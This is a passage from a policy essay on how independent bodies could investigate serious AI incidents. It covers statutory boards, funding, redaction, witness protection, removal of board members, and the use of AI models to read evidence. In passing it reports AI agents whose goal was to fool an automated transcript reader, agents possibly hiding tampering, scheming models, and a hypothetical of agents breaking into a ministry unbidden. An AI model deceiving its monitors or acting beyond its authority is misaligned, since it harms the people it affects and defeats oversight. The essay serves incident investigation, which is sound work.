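One option is a statutory board. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. Companies would have to report certain incidents, and anyone else, including journalists and members of the public, could report others. Outside reports matter because under California's law the developer in effect decides whether its own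 incident counts. CSET also looked at healthcare, where relying on voluntary reports had left some incidents unreported and made the data hard to compare.

Among regulators, the European Commission could set up an investigation unit soonest, since it already has powers to demand access to models. But the unit could face the same conflict of interest as the NTSB, which began inside the Department of Transportation in 1967. Congress separated the two in 1975 because the board might have to criticise the department. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is still part of the transport ministry and has a good reputation, but a separate authority regulates the airlines. A unit's credibility seems to depend on whether its investigators may have to judge their own colleagues.

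In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting an embedded team of outside evaluators, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant. When an incident happened, an embedded team would already know the systems and have its legal agreements in place.

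Embedded evaluators' familiarity with a company becomes a problem after an incident. A team that had approved the company's monitoring would be badly placed to explain why it later failed. Embedded evaluators are probably better suited to securing the evidence first and then handing it to someone else.

Apollo Research makes a different case for using outsiders to detect scheming, where a model appears to comply while pursuing another goal. Detecting scheming takes skills that product development doesn't, and an outside group could build them up by working across several developers, though each developer knows its own training runs better than any outsider could. Apollo concedes that this works only if such reviews become normal, rather than a one-off arrangement with a cooperative company.

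**Invited nonprofits.** METR and Redwood Research showed that three people could learn a great deal in six days on terms that OpenAI set. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that today's outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. The company can also end the investigation, which is a more serious weakness for an investigator.

**An international body.** The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed in May 2026 an internationally distributed system through which governments, multilateral bodies and AI companies would jointly detect and respond to incidents. Including the companies makes sense during an incident but becomes awkward once one of them is suspected of causing it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds common criteria for deciding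 when a country should take an incident to other countries, while leaving each country to respond under its own law.

These proposals are mainly about coordination, but governments could still base investigations on them. Chatham House (2026) found from past crises that governance works best when it can draw on existing institutions, experts and monitoring. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that António Guterres asked states on 23 November to agree by next year on a framework with "independent, credible oversight". No state has yet given such a body any logs.

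### Who appoints, who pays and who edits

Members who serve fixed, staggered terms are harder to replace all at once. Letting the body choose its own cases by published criteria would also help, because a minister or a company might never assign it the embarrassing ones.

The AI industry is the obvious source of funding because it has plenty of money. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded watchdog that would answer to the US government, test leading models before release and coordinate a slowdown if serious dangers emerged. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, Hassabis partly modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Industry money need not corrupt an investigator if every large developer must pay a levy regardless of the findings. A fee from the company under investigation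 is much worse. The budget also has to cover computing, or investigators will depend on that company for the model they use to analyze the evidence.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess. No payment should depend on the result. They also suggest rotating staff between reviews, because people who work together for a year tend to become friends. But each newcomer then has to learn the company's systems.

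Amodei's proposed limits on redaction are a good start. They would let the developer remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. However, if a company's training method caused the incident, the cause itself is a trade secret, and the developer could remove it as commercially sensitive. The developer should therefore be able to request a redaction, but a judge or the investigating body should decide whether to allow it.

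Readers also need to know where material has been removed from a report. METR published the findings in its *Frontier Risk Report* about four developers without needing their approval, which is better than the Hugging Face terms. But Charnock and colleagues note that the published version lacks some supporting context and does not mark each omission.

### How much evidence should the public see?

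In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra writes that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Publication also lets scientists assess the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra admits that the Hugging Face team described its methods but did not share its prompts or code.

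Apollo Research thinks it can sometimes be enough for an independent reviewer to examine a developer's sensitive internals and report only whether the developer's claim holds up. This would make the claim more credible without revealing secrets.

Whether a reviewer's honesty and competence are enough to make a finding believable depends on the question. They are enough for most readers if the reviewer reports that a supposedly sealed test had an open internet connection. They are not enough for a finding about motive, because two honest teams can read the same transcript and disagree about whether an agent was trying to get the scorer or the solutions. If a team states its conclusion without the reasoning behind it, readers learn little beyond which team wrote it.

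A credible finding also includes a confidence level for each claim. In the freight broker's case, investigators might report that they were certain which account and model version logged in to the supplier's system, thought it likely that the missing end of the email contributed, and could not determine whether the model had misread the rest of the thread. A single label such as "misaligned" or "software fault" would hide these differences in confidence.

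Members who disagree should be able to publish their reasons beside the finding, as NTSB members can. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), by contrast, left an inspector's dissent out of its published report on an attack in Douma, Syria. The inspector thought people had probably placed two gas cylinders at the site by hand, and in 2019 someone leaked the assessment. The OPCW's director-general replied that the inspector had not seen all the evidence, and a later team concluded that a helicopter had dropped the cylinders, but by then critics had been using the leak against the organisation for years.

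The best test of a finding is for a second team to repeat the analysis. That team should receive the same records but not the first team's conclusions, and it should write its own prompts for any AI model it uses. If the teams agree on the timeline but disagree about the AI's motives, readers know to doubt the findings about motive. This need not double the cost, because the second team could repeat only the steps the finding depends on.

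### Protecting witnesses and honest reporters

An engineer who ignored an alert can reveal more about an incident than most documents can, but has good reasons to keep quiet. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting systems in nine industries and found that few are meant to serve both learning and punishment. A voluntary system that sends reports straight to a regulator won't work if people expect fines. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that each goal may need its own system.

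American pilots can send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including flight attendants and technicians. AI would need reporting channels for on-call staff, testing contractors and business customers, who each see a different part of an incident.

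The identities of people who raise concerns have to stay confidential when findings are published. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record who challenged a risky decision, but that only an outside supervisor see the names. The public would learn that someone objected and what happened next. In a team of six, colleagues could probably guess who it was, so the law also has to forbid retaliation. OpenAI fired three safety employees over information they allegedly shared with evaluators, which has probably made the risk of retaliation seem more real to their former colleagues.

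Evaluators need protection too. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report serious concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. They also propose that developers promise by contract not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. These protections should not cover anyone who deletes logs or lies to investigators.

### Bodies that name culprits

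The NTSB investigates causes and leaves others to assign blame. A body that attributes AI incidents will sometimes have to name a company or even a government as responsible, something the OPCW has experience doing.

A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW had blamed Syria for chemical attacks, but it ended in November 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. When chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma in April 2018, OPCW inspectors could establish that someone had used the gas but had no authority to say who. Later that year, member states changed the rules despite opposition from Syria and Russia (Al-Monitor, 2023), which was possible because no member has a veto in the OPCW. The change led to the creation of the Investigation and Identification Team.

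The team worked on Douma from January 2021 to December 2022. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders on apartment buildings, killing 43 people whom the team named, according to the OPCW (2023). International fact-finding bodies commonly use this standard, which is lower than the proof required for a criminal conviction. In remarks published by the OPCW (2023), the team's coordinator explained that the team cannot determine individual criminal responsibility or make a final ruling that a state has broken the treaty, because those decisions belong to courts and the organisation's governing bodies.

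Syria rejected the team's first report, in 2020, "in form and content", according to Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*. The Independent reported that Syria called the second report fabricated, and Rudaw reported that Syria did not recognise the team's authority. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2020) dismissed the first report as a "political put-up job" by Western countries.

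The findings still led OPCW members to suspend Syria's voting rights in April 2021. Russia had blocked the Security Council from sending Syria's case to the International Criminal Court, which made criminal accountability harder. The team never persuaded President Assad's government, which denied its evidence, but it gave other states a basis for acting. The evidence remained after Assad fell in December 2024, and Syria's new government promised to cooperate with the OPCW.

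A body investigating AI incidents could adopt both the standard and the limits. It could find reasonable grounds to believe that a developer's model had attacked a hospital without human direction, and leave damages to a court. It should publish a definition of the standard, because "reasonable grounds" could mean anything from slightly likely to nearly certain.

The RAND Corporation's 2017 report *Stateless Attribution*, which Microsoft sponsored, proposed a global consortium to investigate major cyberattacks. Its members would be experts from technology companies and universities, and no governments would belong. The consortium would investigate with the victims' cooperation and publish its evidence and its confidence in the result. RAND reasoned that governments often accuse one another on the basis of secret intelligence, which the accused can easily dismiss.

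Nobody appears to have created the consortium, and governments and security firms still make most attributions. One likely reason is that a body without governments would lack subpoena power and access to intelligence, so it might know less about a difficult case than the governments it was supposed to check. Companies may also hesitate to accuse a country where they have customers.

AI incidents are easier to investigate in one respect, because the best evidence is usually in the developer's own logs. Investigators therefore need legal access more than they need spies. This is a reason to give the body statutory powers, but doing so makes it more dependent on the government that passed the statute.

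### Can a president dismiss the investigators?

In the United States, the president could probably remove the members of an independent investigating body without good cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot require the president to have good cause for removing members of the Federal Trade Commission, overturning a precedent from 1935. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of other agencies now appear legally precarious.

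The Court decided only the FTC's case and did not define the limits of executive power. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and a board that only investigated and made recommendations could argue that it does none of these things. But the Court also said that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, and subpoenaing an AI developer might well count. Giving the board more power to compel evidence would therefore probably weaken its members' protection from removal.

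On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI board could not claim such a tradition. President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, even though the NTSB's statute lets the president remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The Congressional Research Service suggests other safeguards. Congress could require a quorum before the board acts, as it does for the NTSB, or a supermajority that includes the minority party. The Senate could also refuse to confirm poor nominees. But these rules can backfire, because a president who wants to halt an investigation could remove enough members to leave the board unable to vote. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum that way in January 2025.

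A safer law would limit what a president gains by dismissing board members. It could let career investigators keep collecting evidence when the board has no quorum, and require them to publish the factual record on a fixed date without a board vote. A court could hold a sealed copy. The president could then prevent an official finding of cause but could not suppress the factual record. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no such protections when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed it in the middle of an investigation.

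A body outside the United States, or a nonprofit, avoids this risk but faces others, because a foreign government can cut its budget or a developer can end its contract.

### Too few experts, too close to the industry, and too slow

Very few people can investigate a leading AI model, and many of them have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or have friends who do. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with such ties would be neither practical nor desirable. They prefer that conflicts of interest be disclosed and carefully managed.

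An international mandate does not guarantee that a body will be believed. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a brief about the Hugging Face incident on 21 September 2026. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. People who dislike the panel's conclusions can easily cite these ties to dismiss them, even though the ties do not show that the panel got anything wrong.

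The shortage is less severe than it looks, because an investigation also needs many skills outside AI. Computer forensics specialists can trace an intruder through server logs, accident investigators know how to interview frightened staff, and statisticians can design the reruns. A permanent staff of perhaps a few dozen could borrow model specialists when needed, including from the company involved, as the NTSB does. Those specialists should help establish the facts and leave before the body decides the cause.

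Boards are slow and developers replace models quickly, so a board's findings could be out of date when they appear. Investigators can reduce this problem by publishing in stages. The NTSB typically issues a preliminary report of the facts about a month after an air crash, and it can make urgent recommendations whenever it finds a danger. An AI body could publish a timeline, the models involved and any open vulnerability within a month, then spend longer on why the model acted as it did. The later findings would still be useful if the model had been replaced, because developers reuse training methods from one model to the next.

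### When an AI model reads the evidence

The Hugging Face investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their reading. Charnock and colleagues describe this as delegating substantial analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". It is especially worrying because OpenAI's agents had the goal of fooling an automated reader of those same transcripts.

Human checks can put an upper limit on some error rates. Suppose an AI model labels the motives in 1,300 transcripts, and people reread 100 of them, chosen at random, and find no mistakes in the labels. If the true error rate were 3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the investigators could be fairly confident that the rate was below 3%.

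Random checks often miss rare events, which may be the important ones. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human. If the AI reader had missed three more, a random sample of 100 would have had only about a 21% chance of including any of them. To test for rare events, investigators could instead hide 20 altered transcripts among the real ones and count how many the reader flags. If it flags 18, it probably misses some real cases too, perhaps more than 10% of them, because a clever agent may hide its tampering better than the investigators hid theirs.

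Using another developer's model as a second reader would make shared blind spots less likely. If the company under investigation won't let a competitor see the text, investigators could run a downloadable model on their own machines. That model may be less capable, but it would still help find disagreements, which people could then settle by reading the passages.

A permanent body has an advantage over invited investigators because it can test its readers before an incident and publish their error rates. METR's team had to do its checking during an investigation, with a few days on site.

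### Would a rival government accept secret evidence?

Governments and companies disagree over secret findings even within one country. When the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it cited a method of bypassing their safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. According to Perez, Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Outsiders had no good way to tell who was right. Perez wants the authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence behind such decisions.

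Rival states would have even more trouble believing each other's investigators. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese ministry, and an American board found that no human had directed them. China could reasonably suspect that "misaligned action" was a cover for espionage, and the United States would be just as suspicious if the roles were reversed. The board would have to show that nobody gave an order, which is much harder than showing that somebody did, and most of its evidence would be weights and logs that the other country could not examine.

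Partial disclosure could narrow the disagreement. If the developer had already given outsiders hashes of its log, it could show the ministry only the entries about the ministry's servers and prove that they had not been changed since. This would not rule out an order that was never logged, such as one given in conversation.

The victim's government could also ask the board to run experiments, such as rerunning the agents without a suspicious instruction or with a different target, and experts from a neutral country could watch. Rivals have accepted closer inspection than this. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

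Visiting investigators have secrets too. A government that asks for a test involving a particular server may reveal what its spies know about it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation has to protect the evaluator's private information as well as the developer's. After an incident, a secured enclave could protect both by running the visitors' test without showing it to the developer.

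If the victim is a hostile government, its own records may be the most persuasive evidence, because it can read them without trusting anyone else. If the board's timeline shows an agent copying a file at 3:12 a.m., the ministry can check its own server. A hundred such correct details would make it much harder to dismiss the whole account as an invention, though they would not prove that no human was involved.
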